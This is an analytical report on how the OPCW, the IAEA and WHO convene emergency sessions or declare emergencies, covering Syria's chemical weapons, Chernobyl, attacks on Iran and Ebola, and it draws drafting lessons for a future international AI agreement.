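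Outside Syria, the secretariat can help identify perpetrators only if the state where the attack took place is investigating and asks for help. A government that carried out an attack on its own territory would be unlikely to ask. The decision condemned the Salisbury attack but did not name Russia or instruct the secretariat to identify the culprit.

Members did all of this under the Conference's existing powers, without amending the Convention. They gave the Director-General 30 days to report on initial implementation to all members and to the UN Secretary-General.

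### Whether the Conference had the power

*Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (Kalamanov, 2018) records the objections that the head of Russia's delegation raised at the Conference after the vote. He argued that the Conference, the Council and the secretariat all lacked a mandate to assign responsibility for violations, and that members could create one only by amending the Convention under Article XV. He also argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is an important part of that power. Finally, he argued that the OPCW had no right to evaluate the findings of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which it had not established and which did not report to it.

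The choice between a decision and an amendment determined the result. Under Article XV, a single negative vote at an amendment conference defeats a proposal, so either Russia or Syria could have blocked an amendment alone. A decision of the Conference needed only two thirds of the votes.

In the decision's opening paragraphs, the sponsors cited as their legal basis Article VIII(19), which gives the Conference a general power to take decisions, and Article VIII(20), under which it oversees implementation and reviews compliance. They also acknowledged the Security Council's primary responsibility for peace and security. Paragraph 10 therefore sends the secretariat's findings to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General "for their consideration" and attaches no penalty to them. In his statement, Johnson added the political argument that the decision filled a gap left by Russian vetoes.

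The sponsors have the stronger case on the text. Identifying who used a banned weapon is closely related to reviewing compliance with the ban, and a report does not coerce anyone. Russia's argument is stronger as a prediction, because the secretariat's findings did later lead to a penalty against Syria. But the power to impose that penalty came from Article XII, which every party had accepted on joining. Reading the general powers this broadly does disadvantage states in the minority, because two thirds of those voting can give an organisation tasks that the minority may never have expected it to have.

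An AI agreement could avoid the same dispute with one sentence that either gives its secretariat the power to identify the developer or government responsible for an AI incident, or states that an extraordinary session cannot create that power.

### Money and cooperation after the vote

Carrying out the decision took staff and money, but the special session had only one item on its agenda and did not settle the budget. The states that had opposed the decision in June therefore had a second chance to oppose it in October, when the draft budget for 2019, which included the costs of the new work, came before the Executive Council. McLeish records 27 votes in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions, which left the budget one vote short of approval.

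The Conference took up the matter again at its regular session in November. China and Russia proposed a working group to review the plans for implementing the June decision, but their proposal lost by 82 votes to 30. The Conference then passed the budget by 99 to 27. If opponents had gathered enough votes to block the budget, the secretariat would have had a new task without the funds to carry it out. A clause on extraordinary sessions could reduce this risk by letting such a session approve emergency spending up to a fixed limit.

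The vote also made later cooperation harder. The Trench notes that members prefer to decide by consensus but have resorted to majority votes on Syria since June 2018. The treaty review in November 2018 ended without a final report, mainly because members could not agree on what it should say about Syria. The special session accounts for only part of this division, since some of it was older and the attacks would have caused bitter disputes in any forum.

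### From the first findings to a suspension

The secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which published its first report in April 2020, 22 months after the decision. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once in attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017. In a second report, on 12 April 2021, it blamed Syria for an attack on Saraqib in February 2018.

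In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the facilities involved in the Ltamenah attacks, and to correct its earlier declaration. Syria did not comply. On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in either body. It did so at a regular session, which the OPCW had split into two sittings because of the pandemic. By then the dispute was on the agenda of regular sessions, so members did not need an emergency clause to raise it.

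Opposition had shrunk since 2018. According to The Trench's comparison of the two votes, Botswana and the Philippines moved from no to yes, eight other states moved from no to abstention, and no state moved from yes to no. The investigators' findings may have persuaded some of the states that moved, but the voting figures do not show why they changed their votes.

A two-thirds majority means two-thirds of all members in the Council, but only two-thirds of those voting for or against in the Conference. This difference affected the outcome more than once. The table applies both rules to each vote.

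| Vote | For | Against | Two thirds of those voting | Two thirds of all members | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, April 2018: joint Salisbury inquiry | 6 | 15 | Fails | Fails | Rejected |
| Conference, June 2018: identifying perpetrators | 82 | 24 | Passes | Fails | Adopted |
| Council, October 2018: budget | 27 | 5 | Passes | Fails | Rejected |
| Conference, November 2018: budget | 99 | 27 | Passes | Fails | Adopted |
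| Conference, April 2021: suspending Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | Passes | Fails | Adopted |

Under the Council's rule, the Conference would have needed 129 votes and could have adopted none of these measures. Many members of a large agreement do not attend or prefer not to take sides, so requiring "two thirds of the parties" instead of "two thirds of those present and voting" may make emergency decisions almost impossible. The drawback of the looser rule is that it let the Conference suspend a member's rights with the support of fewer than half of the members.

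### Syria's return

The government that had fought the investigations fell in December 2024, and its successor opened sites and records to the OPCW. On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal with 67 sponsors. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) described the sanction as the first of its kind against any member. Russia told the Security Council that it was pleased with the consensus but again accused the secretariat of having politicised the matter for years, according to an automatic transcript in United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

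Because the conditions for lifting the suspension had proved too rigid, the Conference authorised the Council in November 2025 to restore Syria's rights on the basis of progress. The 2021 decision had required the Director-General to confirm that Syria had completed every measure demanded of it. Abdulghany writes in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*, an analysis published by a Syrian human rights group, that 19 of the 26 issues the secretariat had raised were still open as late as 29 June 2026. Parties that adopt an emergency measure would do well to decide at the same time who can end it if circumstances change.

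The work in Syria continues. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the regular session in November that inspectors had found equipment early that month that was probably connected with making or using chemical weapons (Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026)). Syria has asked for a timetable to complete the work and end the exceptional measures against it.

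### Other special sessions

The 2018 session appears to be the last that members have requested. OPCW's *Report of the Fifth Special Session of the Conference* (2023) covers the treaty's fifth periodic review, held in May 2023, rather than a later session requested by members. The periodic reviews have their own numbering.

Johnson told Parliament that the special session in 2018 was the first any party had obtained since 2002. In 2002, members used the same clause to remove the OPCW's Director-General, José Bustani. They could do so because the clause sets no trigger for calling a session. If an agreement asks the head of its secretariat to certify a trigger, a head who knows that an extraordinary session can dismiss them may hesitate to certify something that powerful members would rather ignore. The drafter could exclude dismissal from the business of such sessions, or allow it only on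 stated grounds and after a hearing.

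## Sessions called by a governing board: the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its 35-member Board of Governors can meet within two or three days of an event at the request of a single member. Its plenary, the General Conference, normally takes at least a month to convene. States have called on both bodies in emergencies, with very different results.

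### How the Board and the General Conference meet

Article VI of the IAEA's founding Statute provides that the Board of Governors meets "at such times as it may determine" (English text printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974). Under Rule 11 of the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, the Board must meet if "any Member of the Board", the chair or the Director General requests it. The rule does not limit the grounds for a request, and nobody has to second it.

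The Director General's right to call a meeting fills a gap left by the Chemical Weapons Convention. Rule 8 also requires the Director General to notify the Board urgently of any fact that may require its intervention. A concern raised by inspectors can therefore lead to a meeting of governments even if no government takes it up.

Governors must receive notice and the provisional agenda at least 72 hours before a meeting, but the chair can waive the 72-hour limit for both in exceptional circumstances. No notice is needed if the Board set the date at an earlier meeting. Meetings are private unless the Board decides otherwise, which makes it easier for a state to present sensitive evidence.

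Because a single state can bring the governors together, safeguards against misuse have to apply after the meeting opens. A simple majority of those voting can delete an item from the agenda, so the state cannot force the Board to discuss its complaint. If the Board rejects a proposal, nobody can reintroduce it within four months unless two thirds of those voting agree.

The Board can also make decisions more easily than the Executive Council for chemical weapons. Most Board decisions pass if more governors vote for them than against, as long as 24 of the 35 are present. Even the budget needs only two thirds of those voting, while the Council requires two thirds of all its members.

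An IAEA member without a seat on the Board can request a Board meeting only on an urgent matter arising from Article XII.A.6 of the Statute, which concerns inspectors and their access to sites. On any other matter, it needs the Director General, the chair or a Board member to make the request.

The General Conference is harder to convene. Under Article V of the Statute, as published by the IAEA, it holds a special session if the Board or a majority of all members requests one. The IAEA's *Rules of Procedure of the General Conference* set the timing:

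- If one member asks for a session, the others have 30 days to say whether they agree.
- The session must open within 90 days of the Board's request, or of the day on which support reaches a majority.
- The Director General must give 30 days' notice and send out the agenda 20 days ahead.

A member that starts alone may therefore wait four months. The Board's route is shorter and needs far fewer supporters than a majority of the membership, which in 1986 was 57 of the IAEA's 113 members.

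### Chernobyl: two treaties in five months

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout spread across Europe. The Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). Five months later, the IAEA's members adopted one convention on reporting such accidents and another on emergency help.

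| Date | Step | Days after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May 1986 | The Group of Seven industrial democracies calls for a convention on reporting accidents | 9 |
| 21 May | The Board decides to convene experts to draft the agreements | 25 |
| 13 June | The Board requests a special session of the General Conference | 48 |
| 21 July to 15 August | Experts from 62 states draft both conventions | 86 to 111 |
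| 22 September | The Board sends the drafts to the General Conference | 149 |
| 24 September | The special session opens | 151 |
| 26 September | The General Conference adopts both conventions and opens them for signature | 153 |
| 27 October | The convention on early notification enters into force | 184 |
| 26 February 1987 | The convention on assistance enters into force | 306 |

Most of the dates before the session come from the IAEA Board's 1986 report, *Measures to strengthen international co-operation in nuclear safety and radiological protection*. *Multilateral conventions*, Watanabe's review in the IAEA's bulletin, describes the May meeting as a special session of the Board and gives the dates the two treaties took effect.

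The special session of the General Conference saved only five days, because the regular annual session was due to open on 29 September. It opened 103 days after the Board's request. The IAEA's rules set a limit of 90 days, so the first item in the IAEA's *Provisional Agenda* (1986) was to suspend the rule that set this limit.

The Board's meeting in May made more difference, because it gave the experts time to finish drafting before the plenary met. If the governors had waited for the regular session in September, the drafting would probably have started only then. A board that cannot adopt a treaty itself is still useful in an emergency, because it can start the work that the plenary will need.

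### Why agreement was possible

The subject was narrow. The convention on early notification requires a state to notify affected states "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, of an accident whose radioactive release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. The state must then supply what it knows about the accident, such as its time, place and assumed cause, the material released and the weather that will carry it. Each party must also name a point of contact that is available at all times, but the convention does not require governments to rebuild or close reactors.

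The experts could also work from IAEA guidelines of 1984 on mutual emergency assistance and of 1985 on reportable events and the exchange of information (Watanabe). The Group of Seven's statement shows that those governments wanted a convention that built on these guidelines (IAEA, 1986). The Soviet Union had helped to write the guidelines on reporting. When asked what difference a treaty would have made in April, Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, told reporters that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

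The Soviet Union began cooperating early. In May, Soviet officials promised to send the IAEA radiation readings from seven monitoring stations, one about 40 miles from Chernobyl, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. At a technical review in late August, the Soviet delegation supplied "copious information" about the plant and the accident, according to a speaker in the IAEA's record of the special session. The conventions suited Moscow because they dealt with future accidents. West European governments estimated their losses from Chernobyl at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Soviet Union refused to consider compensation. If the session had tried to settle compensation, it would probably have lost Soviet support.

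To reach consensus, the 94 delegations set aside proposals for stricter duties. Several countries wanted governments to report accidents with nuclear weapons as well. The Netherlands wanted states to voluntarily report any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, even before contamination seemed likely to cross a border. The conference referred such proposals to the Board. The five states that then acknowledged having nuclear weapons made only a voluntary pledge to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour.

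The Dutch proposal addressed a weakness in the convention. The head of the Soviet delegation attributed the delay in April to a failure to understand the scale of the accident and to realise that contamination would spread beyond Soviet territory. A government that makes the same mistake under the convention may sincerely believe it has nothing to report. A duty tied to something the operator can observe at once, such as an evacuation, avoids this problem. An equivalent rule for AI incidents would require a developer to report an emergency shutdown of a system without first having to judge whether the harm will reach other countries.

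### How the first convention took effect in a month

The convention on early notification needed the consent of only three states, and it entered into force 30 days after the third consented. A state could consent by signing, unless it made its signature subject to ratification. Three states had consented this way by the end of the first day, according to the official text, IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

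Fifty countries signed both agreements immediately, including the United States and the Soviet Union, but many of those signatures still needed ratification at home, so the convention bound only a small group when it first came into force. A provisional application clause let other states apply it before they had ratified, and most countries with nuclear power plants said they would observe it voluntarily until it took effect. An AI agreement could copy both the provisional application clause and the low threshold of three parties. The threshold is less suitable for a duty that states will accept only if their rivals do, because the first three parties would be bound while the others waited.

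The convention has no procedure for calling an emergency meeting of its parties. An affected state may ask the notifying state for further information or consultations, and a majority of parties can require a conference on amendments. Governments that want to meet about an accident can do so through the Board. An agreement without a comparable board would need to include both the duty to notify and the right to call a meeting in the same text.

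### Fukushima: a slower response to a harder question

An earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Governments then considered stricter reactor safety rules, mainly under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a separate 1994 treaty whose parties normally meet every three years. At a scheduled meeting in April 2011, the parties agreed to hold an extraordinary meeting, which took place from 27 to 31 August 2012, more than 17 months after the accident. The interval gave them time to study what had gone wrong, but the meeting was extraordinary only because it fell outside the three-year cycle.

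Switzerland later proposed an amendment on preventing long-term contamination outside a plant, covering the design of new reactors and improvements to existing ones. The parties considered it at a diplomatic conference on 9 February 2015, almost four years after the accident. Instead of the amendment, they adopted by consensus the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains similar principles but is not binding.

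After Chernobyl, states promised to share information. The amendment Switzerland proposed after Fukushima was harder to adopt because it could have required expensive work at plants already running, and it needed ratification by three quarters of the parties to enter into force. A faster extraordinary meeting would not have removed either obstacle. An emergency session on AI could probably likewise agree more easily on reporting and assistance than on limits to how companies build their models, unless the parties had already negotiated those limits.

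### Board meetings on attacks in Ukraine and Iran

The Board generally meets five times a year, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors* page. In recent years, members have also used Rule 11 to call meetings about military attacks.

| Event | Who asked for the meeting | Board met | Days after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | Canada and Poland, on behalf of Ukraine | 2 March 2022 | 6 |
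| Israel's strikes on Iran, 13 June 2025 | Iran, supported by Russia, China and Venezuela | 16 June 2025 | 3 |
| US and Israeli strikes on Iran, 28 February 2026 | Russia; Iran made the same request | 2 March 2026 | 2 |

When Ukraine was attacked in 2022 and Iran in 2025, neither had a seat on the Board, so each had to rely on members to request a meeting. Both succeeded because they had friends among the 35 members. A state with fewer allies might not find a sponsor, particularly if the attacker is a powerful trading partner. An AI agreement with a small board could avoid this problem by letting any party request a meeting about an incident that affects its territory.

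The June 2025 request came on a Friday, while the Board was already holding its quarterly session. *UN nuclear watchdog's board to meet over Israel's Iran strikes, diplomats say* (Deccan Herald, 2025) reports that diplomats gave different accounts of which member had first clearly asked for a meeting. The confusion did not prevent the meeting, since one request was enough. Under a clause with a deadline, though, it could cause a dispute about when the time limit began to run, so the drafter should require a written request with a recorded time of receipt.

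Russia made its 2026 request in a diplomatic note dated 28 February, the day the strikes began. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, drawing on the Associated Press, reported that the note also mentioned earlier public threats against nuclear sites under IAEA inspection. The IAEA announced the meeting late that Saturday for the following Monday, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UN nuclear agency to hold extraordinary meeting on Iran Monday* (2026). The chair presumably waived the 72 hours' notice, since the meeting was less than 72 hours away.

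Much of that speed was unnecessary. The Greek news site Newsbeast reported that the special meeting was to start at nine in the morning, one hour before a scheduled Board session that already had Iran's nuclear programme on its agenda. Diplomats said there was no sign that Saturday's strikes had hit Iranian nuclear facilities. But Russia gained a separate meeting on the attacks by the United States and Israel, whereas the regular agenda item concerned Iran's own conduct. A special session can therefore be useful to a state that wants to change the subject of a debate, even if the session starts only an hour before the regular one.

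### What the fast meetings achieved

At the meeting on Ukraine, the Board voted on 3 March 2022 by 26 to 2, with five abstentions, for a resolution that deplored Russia's invasion and called on it to stop its actions at Ukrainian nuclear sites. Russia and China voted against but could not block it, because no Board member has a veto. The resolution put the Board's position on record but did not stop Russian forces from attacking and seizing the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, within a day of the vote.

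The meetings on Iran also did not restore normal inspections. Just before the strikes of February 2026, the IAEA stressed in a confidential report the "utmost urgency" of verifying all nuclear material in the country. More than three months later, the agency was still asking for the same kind of access, according to Euronews' *UN nuclear watchdog demands stockpile 'information' from Iran* (2026). In September, Iran rejected the demand for routine inspections as "materially impracticable" under continuing attack, according to Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). Iran also accused the IAEA of failing to respond to the strikes, according to Press TV's *Iran* (2026). Press TV is Iranian state television, so these reports are good evidence of Iran's position but not of whether inspections were impossible.

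The obstacle in these cases was the conduct of the states involved, which the Board could not compel them to change. It could not stop an attack by the United States or Russia, or open a site that Iran kept closed. But in 1986 the Soviet Union had its own reasons to cooperate, and states agreed on two treaties even though the Board took 25 days to start the drafting.

A meeting called quickly can still give governments a shared technical account if the secretariat has something to report. Once a state has cut off access, the inspectors' information is more out of date at each meeting. The board of an AI agreement would face the same problem if a developer's host government withheld the records of an incident. Drafters can reduce that risk by requiring developers and governments to send basic records to the secretariat routinely, so that it already has them when someone calls a meeting.

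## Emergencies declared on expert advice: the World Health Organization

Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, decides whether a disease outbreak is an international emergency. The Director-General takes advice from a committee of experts, and governments do not have to meet or vote. The Regulations took their present form in 2005 and apply to more than 190 countries. They specify who certifies that a trigger has occurred, which the Chemical Weapons Convention does not do for special sessions. Critics have still accused Directors-General of declaring some emergencies too early and others too late.

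### From a local outbreak to a declaration

A "public health emergency of international concern" has three elements: an extraordinary event, a risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and a possible need for a coordinated international response. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the main articles on the procedure, including changes that states adopted in 2024. The steps are as follows:

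1. The affected state assesses the event with a decision tool in Annex 2. A few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, always require notification. For other events, officials ask whether the health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it is likely to spread abroad, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade. Two yes answers oblige the state to notify WHO.
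2. The state notifies WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.
3. If the Director-General thinks there is an emergency, he or she consults the state. If they agree, the Emergency Committee has to advise only on what countries should do. If they still disagree after 48 hours, it also advises on whether there is an emergency.
4. The Emergency Committee meets. The Director-General selects its members from a standing roster of experts, according to WHO (2023). The affected state may present its views but may not have the meeting postponed.
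5. The Director-General alone makes the decision and, if there is an emergency, issues temporary recommendations.

The 24-hour deadline runs from the assessment, not from the first case. Under the Regulations, officials are expected to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but a government that does not look for cases has nothing to assess. WHO can therefore also act on reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them. If the government refuses WHO's offer of help, WHO "should" (before the 2024 amendments, "may") share what it knows with other states when the risk is large enough to justify it.

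The Regulations do not require governments to meet after a declaration, although WHO's governing bodies can hold special sessions. The Executive Board held one on Ebola in January 2015, more than five months after the Director-General declared an emergency in West Africa.

### Recommendations that expire

Temporary recommendations are non-binding advice to countries on measures such as screening travellers, isolating patients and handling goods. They lapse three months after the Director-General issues them, unless he or she extends them for up to three months at a time. They cannot continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. WHO can then issue standing recommendations, as it did after the COVID-19 and mpox emergencies. ASIL's *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* notes that the Regulations set no limit on how long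 these last.

An automatic lapse can leave gaps. WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024* records updated sets of recommendations on 18 November 2024, 27 February 2025 and 9 June 2025. Unless the Director-General extended them separately, the November set lapsed nine days before its replacement and the February set 13 days before. Such gaps matter little when the recommendations are only advice, but if an interim measure under an AI agreement bound developers, they could lawfully resume the activities it had stopped until it was renewed. The clause should therefore require a review some weeks before the measure expires.

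### Eight outbreaks compared

In the table, the first warning is the date when WHO learned of the outbreak or a government announced it. For mpox in 2024 there is no single clear date, so the table uses the date of WHO's first public notice of rising cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Congo below).

| Outbreak | First warning | First committee meeting | Declaration | Days from warning to declaration | Main criticism |
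|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 13 | Overreaction, and secrecy about the committee's members |
| MERS | 22 September 2012 | 9 July 2013 | None, after ten meetings | – | Inconsistent use of the criteria |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | Delay |
| Ebola, Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 October 2018 | 17 July 2019, at the fourth meeting | 350 | Weighing economic harm against a declaration |
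| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | A week lost while the committee was divided |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | Delay, and no consensus in the committee |
| Mpox | 23 November 2023 | 14 August 2024 | 14 August 2024 | 265 | Slow response to rising cases in Africa |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 15 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 | Late detection of the outbreak |

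An emergency declaration can come too late even if it is made on the day the committee first meets. In 2024 the Director-General decided within hours of receiving the committee's advice, but cases had been rising for months before he convened it. The Regulations set no deadline for holding the first meeting after the first warning. Drafters who want a fast certification need to set one, because limiting how long the committee deliberates would not have helped in 2014 or 2024.

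MERS, a respiratory disease that people can catch from camels, was a harder case. It spread to several countries and caused more than 180 infections in South Korea in 2015. The committee met ten times and repeatedly advised against a declaration, mainly because it saw no sustained spread in the wider community. Its advice may well have been right, since the disease did not become a pandemic. The meetings also kept governments informed without a declaration.

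### Too early in 2009 and too late in 2014

Most of the anger over H1N1 influenza concerned WHO's decision on 11 June 2009, after the emergency declaration, to move to phase 6, the top of a separate scale for influenza pandemics. This activated vaccine contracts that several governments had signed in advance. The disease proved milder than many had feared, and governments were left with large stocks of unused vaccine.

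In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators, accused WHO and governments of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. The *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported the same month that experts who had helped write WHO's influenza guidance had ties to drug companies. WHO had also named only the committee's chair until the emergency was over, saying that secrecy protected the other members from outside pressure.

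In 2011, an independent review led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. It did criticise the secrecy and the lack of a consistent measure of the pandemic's severity. Researchers later estimated that the virus had killed about 284,000 people in its first year, some 15 times the number that laboratories had confirmed. The vaccine purchases are therefore easier to criticise as an overreaction than the declaration is.

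Critics said WHO responded too slowly to Ebola in 2014. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned in June that the disease was out of control in West Africa, but the committee first met in August, after more than 900 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed over 11,000. An assessment panel led by Dame Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, concluded in 2015 that WHO's delay was unjustified. Internal messages obtained by the Associated Press showed that senior officials had worried in June about angering the affected countries and damaging their economies.

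The criticism after 2009 plausibly made officials more cautious in 2014, though the evidence is circumstantial. Declaring phase 6 had expensive consequences that governments had agreed to beforehand, whereas declaring an emergency over Ebola would mainly have brought attention, advice and perhaps money. An official can declare an emergency earlier if the declaration does not automatically commit anyone to large costs. Drafters of an AI agreement could therefore let a declaration trigger an urgent meeting and leave any restriction on developers to a separate decision.

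### How the committees reach their advice

In 2020, Lucia Mullen of Johns Hopkins University and her colleagues reviewed 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks. They found that committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely and applied them inconsistently, and that many statements did not explain which criteria an event had met. A government cannot tell from such a statement whether a similar outbreak would qualify as an emergency.

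The clearest example of reasoning outside the criteria came in June 2019, when Ebola had spread from Congo to Uganda. The committee advised against a declaration for the third time, and its acting chair told reporters that a declaration would bring little benefit and could do a lot of harm. The concern was that other countries would close borders and suspend flights, which would hurt Congo's economy and the response itself. The usefulness of a declaration is not part of the definition of an emergency. Mark Eccleston-Turner and Adam Kamradt-Scott, who study global health law and politics, argued in 2019 for more transparency about such decisions.

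The committee may have been right about the likely harm, and it would be odd to require an adviser to ignore it. But if members weigh consequences as well as facts, a finding of "no emergency" can mean either that the outbreak is not serious enough or that a declaration would backfire, and governments should respond differently in each case. A drafter could ask the experts to report on each criterion separately and let the official who decides weigh the consequences of a declaration.

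COVID-19 exposed another weakness. When the committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, its members were almost evenly divided over whether the outbreak was an emergency, and some objected to having only a yes-or-no choice. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency until the committee reconvened on 30 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the global response, concluded in 2021 that he could have done so at the earlier meeting. It also found that many countries did little in February, after the declaration, so an extra week of warning might have changed less than critics of the delay suppose.

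In July 2022 the committee on mpox split again, with nine members against declaring an emergency and six in favour. Tedros declared one anyway, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support. The Regulations allow this because the committee only advises. If the committee had held the power to decide, a majority vote would have rejected the declaration and a consensus rule would have prevented any decision.

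WHO has answered part of the criticism about secrecy. Its page on mpox in 2024 lists the committee's members and their posts. WHO publishes summaries of the committee's discussions but not transcripts, so outsiders still cannot follow how individual experts reached their views.

### The price of reporting an outbreak

When a country reports an outbreak, other countries may ban its travellers and exports within days. In *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations (77th WHA, 2024)*, Berman and Sharma (2024) argue that this gives states strong incentives to delay reporting. They think China probably hesitated to report COVID-19 for this reason.

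South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus quickly, and other countries responded with travel restrictions. Its scientists identified the variant in November 2021, and the government told WHO on 24 November. Britain announced a ban on flights from southern Africa the next day, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed restrictions too. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill in genetic sequencing. Omicron was already present elsewhere, and countries that had looked less carefully avoided the restrictions, at least for a time.

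Temporary recommendations offer little protection against travel bans and similar restrictions. The Stocking panel found that during the West African epidemic, nearly a quarter of WHO's member states imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended. Article 43 of the Regulations requires a state that significantly interferes with traffic to inform WHO within 48 hours of doing so and give its reasons, but there is no penalty for giving poor reasons.

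Under the Regulations, WHO may not make a state's notification generally available to other states until it has declared an emergency or one of a few exceptions applies. This confidentiality encourages a government to report early, while it is still unsure. But its neighbours may lose days in which they could have prepared, and the protection ends when WHO declares an emergency, which is when trade and travel bans become most likely.

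A state that reports a dangerous AI model could suffer similarly if others blocked its developers' products while less careful states kept quiet. To reduce that risk, parties could agree that for a fixed period, such as 30 days, they would not restrict a reporting state's products more than the experts recommend. They would probably want an exception for immediate danger. A state could abuse the exception, but it would at least have to defend its reasons to the other parties.

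### A higher tier, but no early warning

The 2024 amendments took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. They create a "pandemic emergency" above the ordinary emergency. The Director-General can declare one only for a communicable disease that meets four conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
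- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The words "at high risk" let the Director-General act on a forecast, before hospitals fill. But an outbreak must meet all four conditions, so the new tier does not make it easier to raise an alarm early. Experts whom Berman and Sharma cite had asked for graded levels, starting with a high-risk outbreak in a single country. Negotiators discussed an "early action alert" below the existing emergency but left it out of the final text.

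The higher tier also adds few legal duties. The amended articles on recommendations and medical supplies apply to both tiers, because they cover emergencies "including a pandemic emergency". The pandemic agreement that WHO's members adopted in May 2025 would make the higher tier matter more, because participating vaccine makers would have to set aside a share of their production during a pandemic emergency. States have not yet agreed on the annex containing those rules. In May 2026 they seemed likely to give themselves another year to do so, according to The Straits Times' *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026).

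Amendments to the Regulations bind every party that does not reject them in time. WHO gave most states until 19 July 2025 to do so. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July, on grounds of national sovereignty, and other states, including Italy, also rejected them. A few states had not accepted an earlier change to the timetable, so their deadline was 19 March 2026, and the amendments were to take effect for them on 19 September 2026.

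Every pandemic emergency is by definition also an ordinary emergency, so a state that rejected the higher tier still has its older duties under the Regulations. If the parties to an AI agreement later add a level of alert, they could define it the same way, so that a state that rejects the new level keeps its existing duties.

### Ebola in 2026: a declaration before the committee met

On 17 May 2026, Tedros declared an emergency over an Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda, two days after the outbreak became public. He said on 20 May that this was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening a committee (WHO, 2026). He had consulted both countries' health ministers and considered the need for action urgent.

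The evidence was still limited when WHO acted. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in eastern Congo. Two travellers from Congo had also tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital, with no apparent link to each other. Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak, and this species of the virus had no approved vaccine or treatment. Earlier committees had sometimes waited because of uncertainty, but WHO treated it as a reason to act.

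Tedros relied on Article 12(2), under which a Director-General who agrees with the affected states asks the committee only for advice on recommendations. But Article 12(4) lists the committee's advice among the things he must consider in deciding whether there is an emergency, so on a strict reading the advice should come before the decision. The text would be clearer if it allowed a provisional declaration that the committee had to review within a few days.

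The committee met on 19 May and agreed that there was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency. Its chair, Lucille Blumberg, described its main aim as "to support the decision" and to decide whether the event qualified, as quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat*. Those two tasks can conflict, because experts who disagree with a declaration that is already public would have to contradict the official who appointed them, and could confuse governments that had begun to respond. In this case the facts supported the declaration, so the members did not have to choose between supporting it and giving their own judgment.

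WHO softened its formal advice on borders within a week. On 17 May it warned that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade, because people would then use unmonitored crossings. In the temporary recommendations of 22 May (*First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026), WHO said only that it did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry at that time. It also told governments to discourage travel to affected areas and asked every state to report any measure affecting international traffic, which would give WHO a record of which states departed from its advice.

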